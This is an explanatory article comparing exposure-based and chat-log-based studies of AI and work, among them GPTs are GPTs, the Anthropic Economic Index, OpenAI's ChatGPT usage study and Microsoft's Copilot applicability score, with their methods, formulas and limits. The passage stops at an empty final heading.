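# The Anthropic Economic Index compared with Microsoft's, OpenAI's and exposure-based studies of AI and work

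## Exposure: which tasks a language model could speed up

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Four of the best-known studies of which jobs these systems affect measure different things. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) judged whether a language model could make a task much faster. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports from the company that makes Claude, and OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) count what people ask the chatbots to do. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) does the same for Copilot and also estimates how often Copilot succeeded. Measuring what share of workers use AI on the job takes a survey. By early 2026, about 43% of American workers and 36% of British workers reported using generative AI at work, according to figures cited in the latest version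 of *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025).

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

The four studies treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, a framework economists have used since the early 2000s. Researchers decide whether the technology is relevant to each task, then add up the results to get a figure for the occupation. The tasks come from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that covers about 1,000 occupations.

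O\*NET describes work at several levels. The most specific is the task, a statement about what people do in one occupation. The current release of O\*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 tasks. Work activities are more general, and many occupations share them. There are 2,087 detailed activities, 332 intermediate ones and 41 generalized ones. O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*, the file that links the three levels of activity, assigns each detailed activity to exactly one intermediate activity and each intermediate activity to exactly one generalized activity. A task can be linked to several detailed activities or to none.

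Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of economists, one of whose tasks is to compile and analyze data to explain economic phenomena and forecast market trends. That task falls under the detailed activity "Forecast economic, political, or social trends", which belongs to the intermediate activity "Analyze market or industry conditions". The intermediate activity belongs to "Analyzing Data or Information". Only economists have this task, but the intermediate activity appears in 29 occupations, including marketing managers, credit analysts and political scientists.

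Work activities are better suited than tasks to studying chat logs. O\*NET has a single intermediate activity for all programming, while more than 30 occupations have their own programming tasks, and nobody reading a chat about code can tell which of those occupations the user belongs to. But work activities can be too coarse for judging what a model could do. Eloundou and colleagues point to the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which covers both a casino cashier cashing checks at a window and an online merchant emailing a confirmation.

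### How "GPTs are GPTs" rates a task

Edward Felten and colleagues built an earlier index by matching AI applications to the abilities that each occupation requires, and Michael Webb built another by matching the text of patents to the text of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote a rubric specifically for language models.

The test is about time. A task is exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Each task then gets one of three ratings:

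- *Not exposed* (E0): the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- *Exposed to the model alone* (E1): ChatGPT or OpenAI's similar web interface is enough to halve the time.
- *Exposed with added software* (E2): the model alone is not enough, but developers could build software on top of it that would halve the time.

Raters also had a fourth label for tasks that depend on handling images, but Eloundou and colleagues count these tasks as E2 in all their analyses. They acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and they set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than raters imagined.

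Both people and an early version of GPT-4 applied the rubric. The human raters were the researchers, who took the plainly physical activities, and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. They mostly rated detailed work activities without knowing which jobs those belonged to. GPT-4 rated every pairing of task and occupation, using a rubric slightly reworded to bring the model's labels closer to a set of human ones.

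Human and machine ratings of whether the model alone was enough matched on 81% of tasks. About 75% would have matched by chance, because each rater gave the model-alone rating to only about one task in seven. The correlation between their ratings was just 0.22, but it rose to 0.65 for whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software.

### From ratings to a score for the occupation

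To get from tasks to an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues compute three sums. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those ratings, then

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

Alpha is a lower bound on exposure that ignores added software, and zeta is an upper bound that assumes all of that software exists. Beta, the default measure, gives half weight to tasks that need the software because someone still has to invest in building and installing it.

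Take an invented office job with four equal tasks.

| Task | Rating | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Model alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answering written questions | Model alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reconciling company records | Added software | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Carrying paper files | Not exposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.50** | **0.625** | **0.75** |

O\*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and in many of their results Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If carrying files were supplemental in this example and the other tasks were core, β would rise to 0.71.

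The study's headline figures use β, which counts a task as half exposed if the model could speed it up only with added software. By this measure, about 80% of US workers are in an occupation with at least 10% of its tasks exposed, and about 19% are in one with at least half. An occupation in which every task needed added software would score 0.5, the same as one in which the model alone could speed up half of the tasks and could not speed up the rest even with added software.

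The results depend more on how the rubric treats added software than on anything else in it. By the human ratings, 3% of workers have over half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, and up to 49% could have half or more exposed when all added software is counted. *GPTs are GPTs*, in the version published in *Science* in 2024, leads with this contrast, giving 1.8% of jobs for the model alone and just over 46% with added software.

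Exposure on this measure tends to rise with pay and with the preparation a job requires. Mean β in the human ratings is 0.06 for occupations that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, 0.47 for those that typically need a bachelor's degree, and 0.43 for those that need a master's or more. Survey researchers, writers and interpreters rank near the top. In GPT-4's ratings, mathematicians rank first, at 100%, followed by blockchain engineers. GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed on ζ, while the human raters rated 15 that way.

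### What an exposure score leaves out

Exposure is a judgment of technical feasibility, not a forecast that anyone will use a model for the task. Eloundou and colleagues decline to predict when or whether adoption will come, though later studies have tested how well exposure predicts it. Exposure is also not a forecast of job loss, since the rubric does not distinguish between a tool that helps a worker do more and one that replaces the worker. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, likewise points out that neither this index nor Felten's measures deployment or job loss.

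The scores also reflect the technology of their time, because raters had to picture the models then available through ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family. In *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from Cohere Labs, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe the scores as a snapshot of early 2023 that policy analysts still reuse, often without the original cautions. They argue that updating the scores would not be enough to turn them into forecasts. They also note that the task list is American. A Danish study of chatbot adoption, for instance, had to limit itself to occupations that matched cleanly between the US and international classifications.

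A more basic worry is that a job is more than a list of tasks. It also involves judgment, trust and tacit knowledge, and its tasks depend on one another. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Every study that starts from O\*NET has this problem.

### Rating the same tasks with newer models

In 2026 several teams tested whether exposure scores change when models newer than GPT-4 rate the tasks. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the original rubric and identical tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that the models agreed on only 57 to 73% of task labels and that mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. The share of occupations rated high risk ranged from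 3% with one model to 51% with another, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Northwestern University, Yin's own institution. Accountants rank as highly exposed with Claude 4.5 and much lower with Gemini 2.5. The choice of model also changed a county-level estimate of AI's effect on employment from a significant negative to an insignificant positive.

Some change in the ratings since 2023 would be reasonable, because AI systems can do more now. But the three newer models are of roughly the same generation, so progress does not explain why they disagree. Yin and her coauthors regard the whole method as circular, because it uses the technology under study to measure that technology's reach. Lund and colleagues observe that the models disagree most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental with physical work, while ratings of purely physical or purely linguistic work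 are stable.

Other evidence is more favorable to the method, at least for ranking jobs. Henseke and colleagues gave nine models a similar rubric, with a 25% time saving as the threshold, and applied the ratings to British survey data. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model, but the rank correlations between models were between 0.74 and 0.92. Switching between versions from one vendor changed the ratings as much as switching vendors did.

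This is hard to reconcile with the Northwestern article, in which the models' rankings barely correlate. Differences in study design probably explain some of the discrepancy. Henseke and colleagues had the models rate 44 broad activities within 25 groups of occupations, and asked for probabilities instead of a single label so that borderline cases would not switch entirely from one category to another. They also weighted every model's ratings by the same set of workers' reports of what matters in their jobs.

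Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found even closer agreement, with correlations of about 0.97 between their main model's occupation scores and those of two other models. But their index measures how feasible it is to train an AI system on a task by reinforcement learning, which means letting it practice and grading the results. The models also first decide whether each task needs a physical body. About 44% of tasks do, and these score zero. The models agree on more than 93% of these yes-or-no decisions, so part of the high correlation comes from a distinction that is easy to make.

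On balance, the rankings deserve more trust than levels such as the 80% and 19% in the original headline. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin wants researchers to publish the range of exposure scores across measurement approaches instead of one number, though she doesn't propose abandoning the scores.

### Giving the raters evidence

Another response is to give the rater more information. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, object that a model answering from memory offers no evidence anyone could check. They collected more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and 19,000 research abstracts. For each of 18,796 pairings of occupation and task, a search system looked for relevant passages and passed up to six to the rating model, along with O\*NET survey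 data on working conditions, such as how much the job depends on face-to-face contact. They kept the 50% test but updated the imagined system to a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use office software.

The added material made the labels much more stable. Without it, changing only the model's temperature, a setting for how random its answers are, altered more than 20% of labels; with it, the same change altered less than 1.6%. Five judges, all of them the paper's authors or members of their research group, then reviewed 200 cases in which the two methods disagreed. They saw the labels in random order, and the majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70% of cases, but the judges' agreement with one another was only moderate.

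More tasks were rated as not exposed than in the GPT-4 ratings of 2023, even though the rubric described a more capable system. Exposure for data entry keyers fell from 89% to between 39% and 52%, depending on which of three models did the rating. Exposure for market research analysts rose from 53% to at least 75%.

The search found relevant passages for at least one task in only about 60% of occupations, with thin coverage of construction and factory work. Much of the consistency across repeated ratings must therefore come from the rest of the procedure, which includes the survey data and instructions to reason through subtasks. Models that each give consistent ratings can also disagree with one another. With the same procedure, customer service representatives score 50% when Google's Gemma does the rating and 88% when Mistral's Ministral does.

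## Usage: what people ask Claude and ChatGPT to do

Chat logs, unlike exposure scores, record what people have asked a model to do. Studies of the logs mostly report usage shares, the fraction of a platform's conversations or messages that belong to a given task or activity. Shares add up to 100%, so a task's share can fall even as more people use the chatbot for it. The logs don't cover people who don't use the platform, so a usage share can't show, for example, what proportion of accountants use AI for accounting.

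The Anthropic Economic Index began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which sorted conversations with Claude by O\*NET task. In September 2025, OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages to ChatGPT. Google published ATLAS, a similar study of Gemini use, in 2026.

| | Handa and colleagues | Chatterji and colleagues |
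|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 1 million conversations, December 16–23, 2024 | Random sample of messages, May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Products included | Claude.ai, Free and Pro plans | ChatGPT, Free, Plus and Pro plans |
| Products left out | Team and Enterprise plans, API | Business, Enterprise and Education plans, API |
| Unit counted | Whole conversation | Single message, read with the messages before it |
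| Categories | O\*NET tasks; five patterns of collaboration | 24 topics; asking, doing or expressing; O\*NET work activities |
| Privacy | Automated sorting; results only for tasks with enough conversations and users | Automated sorting; a secure "clean room" for linking messages to users' jobs |
| How work use is identified | Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task? | Is the message for paid work? |

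Other software uses the API to call a model directly. OpenAI's sample also leaves out ChatGPT users who are under 18 or logged out, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*.

The two tests in the last row of the table can classify the same conversation differently. A conversation in which someone plans their own meals passes Anthropic's test, because dietitians plan meals, but fails OpenAI's. Of the conversations that passed Anthropic's test, 23% had nothing to do with the user's work.

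### From a conversation to an O\*NET task

O\*NET has too many tasks for a model to choose among them in a single prompt, so Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange them in a tree. The tree had 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower groups in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. Sorting then took four steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether the conversation possibly involved an occupational task. Conversations that failed this test went no further.
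2. Claude chose the best-fitting broad group, then a narrower group within it, then one task.
3. Anthropic dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, to protect privacy and reduce noise.
4. Each remaining conversation counted toward the occupation that its task belongs to. If several occupations shared the task, they split the count equally.

Many conversations fit more than one task. Allowing up to three tasks per conversation gave similar results, so the published figures use one.

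Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and judged the chosen task acceptable in 86% of them, and the broad group in 95%. They also tested a second method, in which Claude grouped similar conversations into clusters and then matched each cluster to a task. The two methods gave similar shares for broad occupational categories, with correlations of at least 0.95. For individual tasks the correlation was as low as 0.47, partly because O\*NET lists many near-duplicate tasks. The Index is therefore more reliable for broad kinds of work than for any single task.

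Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of Claude conversations in the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index. Arts, design and media came next with 10.3%. About 36% of occupations showed some use of Claude in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11% in at least half and only 4% in at least three quarters. Physical therapists just reached the one-quarter threshold, with use in tasks such as research and patient education but not in hands-on treatment.

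The 36% measures how widely use has spread across O\*NET's list of occupations. It doesn't take into account how many people work in each occupation, and a task qualifies with 15 conversations, however many people do it for a living. In a larger sample, more tasks would have reached that threshold. Handa and colleagues also found that 57% of occupations had use in at least a tenth of their tasks, and they compare this with the forecast in *GPTs are GPTs* that 80% of workers could have at least a tenth of their work affected. The gap between these figures doesn't measure how far adoption lags behind exposure, because the first is a share of occupations and the second is a share of workers.

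Claude use in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree was 1.5 times what their baseline share would predict, but only 0.58 times in jobs that need more preparation. Mean exposure in *GPTs are GPTs* is nearly the same for both groups. Handa and colleagues suggest that physical work, regulation and sensitive information may limit use in the most specialized jobs.

### Automation and augmentation

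The Index also records how people work with Claude. A model classifies each conversation under the best-fitting of five patterns, or under none if there is too little evidence.

- *Directive*: the user hands over the whole task with little further exchange.
- *Feedback loop*: the user mostly reports results back, for example by pasting in each new error message.
- *Task iteration*: the user and Claude refine a piece of work together.
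- *Learning*: the user wants an explanation.
- *Validation*: the user asks Claude to check work already done.

Anthropic calls the first two patterns automation and the other three augmentation. The first edition classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. Human reviewers agreed with the assigned pattern in about 91% of 150 cases.

Economists usually reserve "automation" for technology that takes over work from people, but the Index applies the label based only on what happens in the chat. If a user takes Claude's first draft and spends an hour rewriting it elsewhere, the Index still counts the conversation as automation. Handa and colleagues say the true share of augmentation may therefore be higher than measured.

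### How the Index has changed

Anthropic repeated the measurement on Claude.ai in later editions. The figures below come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) and the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026). Their shares for the first edition differ slightly from the 57% and 43% originally reported, apparently because the later reports include unclassified conversations in the total.

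| Edition's data | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Appel and colleagues presented the August rise in automation as a sign that users were trusting Claude with more, but some of the rise came from switching to a newer model as the classifier. When they ran the August data through the previous model, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. The decline in November was no larger than that difference. There is decent evidence that automation rose over the year as a whole, but the changes between editions are hard to interpret.

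The choice of product makes a much bigger difference. The September 2025 report was the first to cover business traffic through the API, and Appel and colleagues classified 77% of it as automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai. The higher share is unsurprising because when a company's software sends the requests, there may be nobody there to discuss a draft.

In January 2026 Anthropic began labeling conversations as work, coursework or personal, and work was the most common. The label fixed a weakness of the first edition, which matched conversations to occupational tasks but did not distinguish professionals from amateurs.

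Earlier reports each drew on seven days of data, and the first edition's main week ended just before Christmas. Starting with the June 2026 edition, Anthropic samples some conversations every day and includes Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude carries out more independently. Personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. A single week of data can easily catch or miss a brief peak, such as the one in tax questions, which were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

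The same edition shows that the way people delegate depends heavily on the product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a single human prompt.

### What people do with ChatGPT

Most use of ChatGPT's consumer plans is not for work. Chatterji and colleagues found that the non-work share of messages grew from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. Work messages roughly tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, while non-work messages grew eightfold. In an update for early 2026, OpenAI reported that the balance between the two had continued in line with past trends.

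"Non-work" here includes studying, because only messages for paid work count as work. A separate study with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), applied Anthropic's three categories (work, coursework and personal use) to 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55 to 64% in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. The volunteers were paid online micro-workers, many of them students, so the proportions are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. But they do show that a simple split between work and non-work can hide a substantial amount of coursework.

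A broader definition of work can also raise the share of conversations classified as work-related. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) describe academic activity as work-related, and they classified a majority of 37,845 Australian conversations that way. Their data come from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access in return for sharing their logs, so the users differ too.

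Practical guidance, seeking information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations in OpenAI's study. Practical guidance covers tutoring, how-to advice and similar help tailored to the user's situation. Writing is the most common use at work, making up 42% of work-related messages, according to Fortune (2025). In about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to change text they supply, for instance by editing or translating it.

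Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wants. *Asking* means seeking information or advice, *doing* means requesting an output such as a draft or some code, and *expressing* covers messages that seek neither. *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of the study, gives 49% for asking, 40% for doing and 11% for expressing. At work, doing is more common than asking and makes up 56% of messages, according to a summary by the United Nations University. OpenAI's report on the second quarter of 2026 also found that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it.

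### Why coding looks so different on the two platforms

Computer programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, while coding was 36% of Claude.ai use in the Index report published the same day. Fortune compared the two figures. The studies count use differently, but that can explain only part of the gap.

The two figures have different denominators. OpenAI's 4.2% is a share of all messages, including recipes and small talk, whereas the Index leaves out conversations with no link to an occupational task. About 30% of ChatGPT messages were for work, so programming could have made up at most about 14% of work messages, even if every programming message was for work. The Index figure also covers a broader category, which includes all the tasks of computer and mathematical occupations, such as network troubleshooting and data science, while OpenAI's covers only the topic of programming.

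The effect of counting messages instead of conversations is less clear. If debugging takes more messages than the average chat, OpenAI's method would overweight coding and understate the gap. Handa and colleagues tested a related possibility, that programmers inflate their share by opening many short conversations. Counting user accounts instead of conversations barely changed the distribution across occupational categories.

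Product features also play a part, since ChatGPT can make images and Claude.ai produced only text at the time of the first edition. OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026), a running update of its usage figures, that leaving out enterprise accounts and its coding agent, Codex, probably understates technical use. But the Claude.ai figure also excludes business accounts and API traffic, where coding is even more common, so these exclusions can't be the main explanation.

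Differences in who uses the products, and what they choose them for, probably account for most of the gap, though no study has measured how much each factor contributes. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025 and had spread well beyond its early technical audience. Claude's users are more specialized. In the survey that Anthropic began in April 2026, about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of American workers. Programmers may also choose Claude for code and another chatbot for everything else. Neither product's coding percentage is an estimate of how much AI use in the whole economy goes to coding.

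### Why "doing" is not "automation"

OpenAI's doing and Anthropic's automation both suggest handing work to a machine, and it is tempting to treat them as the same thing. An email shows why they aren't. Ma and colleagues, who follow OpenAI's scheme, give "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" as an example of doing. Suppose the user then asks for a shorter version, and after that for a warmer closing line. Applying the two sets of definitions gives these results:

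| What the user does | OpenAI's count | Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a rewrite and stops | One doing message | One directive conversation: automation |
| Requests a rewrite, then makes two corrections | Three doing messages | One task-iteration conversation: augmentation |
| Asks whether the email is polite enough | One asking message | One validation conversation: augmentation |

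OpenAI counts the corrections as two more "doing" messages, and because of them Anthropic doesn't count the conversation as automation. OpenAI classifies each message by what it requests, while Anthropic classifies the whole conversation by how the user and the model divide the work. "Asking" will usually count as augmentation, but "doing" can count as either augmentation or automation.

This helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the 2025 reports: directive use was rising on Claude.ai while asking was growing on ChatGPT. Both trends could be real, because the two studies covered different users and measured different things, and one of them left out conversations unrelated to any job.

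### From the task to the worker

If a third of conversations with Claude concern the tasks of computer occupations, programmers don't necessarily hold a third of the conversations. Handa and colleagues warn against this inference, and Microsoft's Copilot study faces the same problem when it turns conversations into scores for occupations.

In Anthropic's 2026 survey, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing. Managers may also have been more willing than other users to answer the survey.

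OpenAI has tested the link directly. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analyzed more than 800,000 work-related messages from the individual accounts of American ChatGPT users. OpenAI knew these users' job roles because they had stated them when signing up for ChatGPT Business. The roles fell into eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales.

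A model matched each message to one detailed O\*NET work activity. Chin and Richmond then compared that activity with those that O\*NET associates with the user's own occupation. They called an activity generic if it resembled work found in most of the groups, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. The results were:

- 61.5% of messages were generic.
- 21.8% belonged to the user's own occupation.
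- 16.8% belonged to another occupation.

Of the non-generic messages, 43.5% concerned another occupation's tasks. The share was 77% for customer experience workers and 75% for designers, and the lowest among the eight groups was 28%. Of designers' non-generic messages, 28% were closest to engineering work. Troubleshooting computer applications was one of the three most common engineering tasks in every group outside engineering, so a conversation about code is weak evidence that the user is a programmer.

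The 43.5% applies to less than two-fifths of the messages, so crossing into another occupation's tasks accounts for about one in six of all work messages. The boundaries between occupations also depend on a chosen cutoff for how similar two activities must be, and on some manual corrections. If the model mislabels a message, ordinary work can be counted as crossing into another occupation. But Chin and Richmond dropped messages that matched occupations outside their eight groups, such as healthcare, which would hide some real crossing.

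Cross-occupation messages suggest that AI may be widening what people do at work. Typical users in the smallest workspaces, with two to five seats, sent a slightly higher share of cross-occupation messages than those in workspaces with over 100 seats (18.9% against 16.3%), perhaps because they had fewer specialists to turn to. But the study has no record of what these people did before they had ChatGPT. A designer at a small firm, for example, may already have been fixing the website, even if O\*NET doesn't list that as part of a designer's job.

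The generic messages are at least as big a problem for inferring occupations from chat logs. Three in five work messages could have come from almost any of the eight groups. The Index's original method has no generic category, so it must assign an email that passes the first test to some O\*NET task and count it toward the occupations that include that task. Chatterji and colleagues, who also linked messages to users' jobs, found that people in very different occupations use ChatGPT in similar ways. Making decisions and solving problems ranked in the top two work activities for every occupational group with enough data to compare.

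## From usage to occupations: Microsoft's applicability score and Anthropic's observed exposure

Chat logs show what people use a chatbot for but rarely their occupations. Microsoft and Anthropic have both built occupation scores that don't require knowing each user's job. If people often use Copilot to respond to customer inquiries, for example, Microsoft raises the score of every occupation that involves doing so, whoever the users were. Anthropic instead starts from individual tasks and combines its usage data with the feasibility ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*.

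### User goals and AI actions

Tomlinson and colleagues analyzed 200,000 anonymized American conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, which the researchers used to calculate the usage figures for the score. In the other half, users had rated at least one reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers used these ratings to check their estimates of how often Copilot succeeded.

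In a single conversation, the user may be trying to do one kind of work while the chatbot does another. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of someone who asks Copilot how to print something. They classify the *user goal* as operating office equipment and the *AI action* as training other people to use it.

In 40% of conversations, the user's goals and Copilot's actions have no work activities in common. Copilot mostly explains, advises and teaches, which is usually not what the user is trying to do. A person looking something up is gathering information, as a journalist would, while Copilot is providing it, as a librarian would. Buying goods or services is 118 times as common among user goals as among AI actions, while training others in work procedures is 18 times as common among AI actions as among user goals. But when a user asks Copilot to correct the spelling in a paper, the goal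 and the action both count as editing.

GPT-4o summarized the goal and the action in each conversation, then checked each of the 332 intermediate work activities for a match. A conversation could match no activities or several, which then split its count equally. The Anthropic Economic Index instead picks a single task, and with it an occupation, for each conversation, which this method avoids.

The labels are still uncertain. Three of the researchers labeled 100 test conversations, and their agreement with one another ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with them ranged from 0.34 to 0.53. Tomlinson and colleagues say it is often easy to argue both that an activity fits a conversation and that it doesn't.

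### How Microsoft scores an occupation

The applicability score combines three measurements of each activity:

- *Coverage*: whether the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use.
- *Completion*: the share of its conversations in which a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged that Copilot completed the user's task.
- *Scope*: the share in which Copilot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the work the activity involves. Editing a report demonstrates a large part of editing, but explaining what a mitochondrion is demonstrates very little of biological research.

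For each occupation, the calculation is

- applicability = sum of (weight × completion × scope) over all covered activities

The weights, which add up to 1, represent how much of the job each activity makes up. They come from O\*NET surveys in which workers rate each task's relevance and importance, and each extra point on the five-point importance scale doubles a task's weight. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate the sum once for user goals and once for AI actions, then average the two.

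In the latest version of the study, from October 2026, the researchers no longer give credit on the AI-action side for tasks that require touching or moving people or objects. Some activities, such as "Provide general assistance", include both physical and nonphysical tasks, and a chat about one kind doesn't show that Copilot could do the other. GPT-5 identified the physical tasks, and two human reviewers each agreed with it on more than 90% of a sample of 200.

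### Which occupations score highest

Interpreters and translators score highest, at 0.49. Covered activities make up 98% of their weighted work, completion averages 0.88 and scope averages 0.57. Historians, writers and sales representatives of services come next. The figures below are averages for some of the 22 broad occupation groups in the latest version, with more weight given to larger occupations.

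| Occupation group | Coverage | Completion | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Sales | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Community and social service | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Management | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
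| Construction and extraction | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Healthcare support | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Completion is high almost everywhere, so it barely separates the groups. Coverage matters most, and ranking occupations by coverage alone gives an order similar to that of the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Adding the other two measurements changes the ranks of a few occupations substantially. Graphic designers drop from the top 3% to the middle because Copilot often failed at visual design in 2024, and customer service representatives rise from 35th to 7th.

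Food preparation scores higher than management, perhaps because the Copilot data mix private use with work. Preparing food or drink is among the activities most skewed toward user goals, and someone who asks Copilot for help cooking dinner at home can add to that activity's count.

The scores correlate only weakly with occupations' average wages (0.13 when weighted by employment), whereas earlier exposure studies reported a strong positive link. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to large, low-paid sales and office occupations with high scores, which matter less when every occupation counts equally. The link with education is also weak. In the first version, occupations that require a bachelor's degree scored only slightly higher than those that require less.

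Microsoft's scores broadly match the human ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* of what a language model could speed up without added software, with a correlation of 0.73 across occupations. The first version of Microsoft's paper also reported a correlation of 0.91 across broad occupation groups, but averaging over a group hides disagreements about the jobs within it.

### Why the threshold matters

Tomlinson and colleagues warn against using chat data to count affected workers. Almost no American workers have half of their work covered if an activity must make up 1% of Copilot use to count as covered, but almost all do if 0.01% is enough.

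The ranking of occupations changes much less with the threshold, so the researchers recommend using the score only to compare occupations. They chose 0.05% because it leaves roughly the fewest occupations with coverage of exactly zero or 100%. That makes the score good for distinguishing occupations, but it isn't evidence that AI starts to affect a job at 0.05%.

### Anthropic's observed exposure

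In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced observed exposure, which they describe as a measure of "AI displacement risk". A task counts as covered only if, according to *GPTs are GPTs*, a language model can halve the time it takes, with or without added software, and if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. The usage data come from August and November 2025 and include both Claude.ai conversations and API traffic.

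For each occupation, the calculation is

- observed exposure = sum of (share of working time × type of use) over all covered tasks

Type of use is 1 for fully automated use and 0.5 for augmentation.

The feasibility condition excludes little, because tasks rated as not exposed account for only 3% of Claude usage. The usage condition excludes much more. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal constraints, the need for human checks and a lack of suitable software can keep people from using a model for a task it could speed up.

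In computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is 33%, compared with 94% for theoretical exposure. Computer programmers have the highest score of any occupation, at 75%. Customer service representatives follow at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67.1%, according to The Decoder.

Massenkoff and McCrory conclude from the gap between 33% and 94% that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. But part of the gap comes from the half weight for augmentation. If people used Claude for every task in these occupations but always worked through the tasks with it, observed exposure would be at most 50%.

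About 30% of American workers are in occupations that score zero on Anthropic's measure, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. An occupation scores zero when its tasks appear too rarely in the data to reach the threshold, so some of its workers may still use Claude. Microsoft's average score for cooks and food preparation workers is 0.15. Anthropic counts only work-related use, which may explain much of the difference.

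Just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more than those with zero exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. This does not necessarily conflict with Microsoft's weak correlation with wages, because the two ends of a ranking can differ widely even when the correlation across all occupations is modest.

### Weights and other judgment calls

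Microsoft weights tasks by importance and Anthropic by time, and the choice can greatly change an occupation's score. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), for example, 37% of actuaries' tasks are highly exposed, but those tasks take up an estimated 89% of their time. The time shares are uncertain. In an earlier study, Tamkin and McCrory obtained theirs by asking a language model.

Anthropic has also tried a score closer to Microsoft's. In the Index's January 2026 edition, Appel and colleagues weighted each occupation's covered tasks by importance and by how often Claude succeeded. Observed exposure has no separate term for success, so a task Claude often gets wrong can count as much as one it nearly always gets right.

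Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge judgment calls at every step, including how much use is enough and how much less augmentation should count than automation. They report that the ranking of occupations stays nearly the same under many alternatives. That supports the ranking, but it doesn't show whether the right figure for programmers is 75% or much lower. Yu cautions against reading the score as observed adoption, because it also depends on the threshold, the feasibility condition and the extra weight for automation.

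### Scoring the same job both ways

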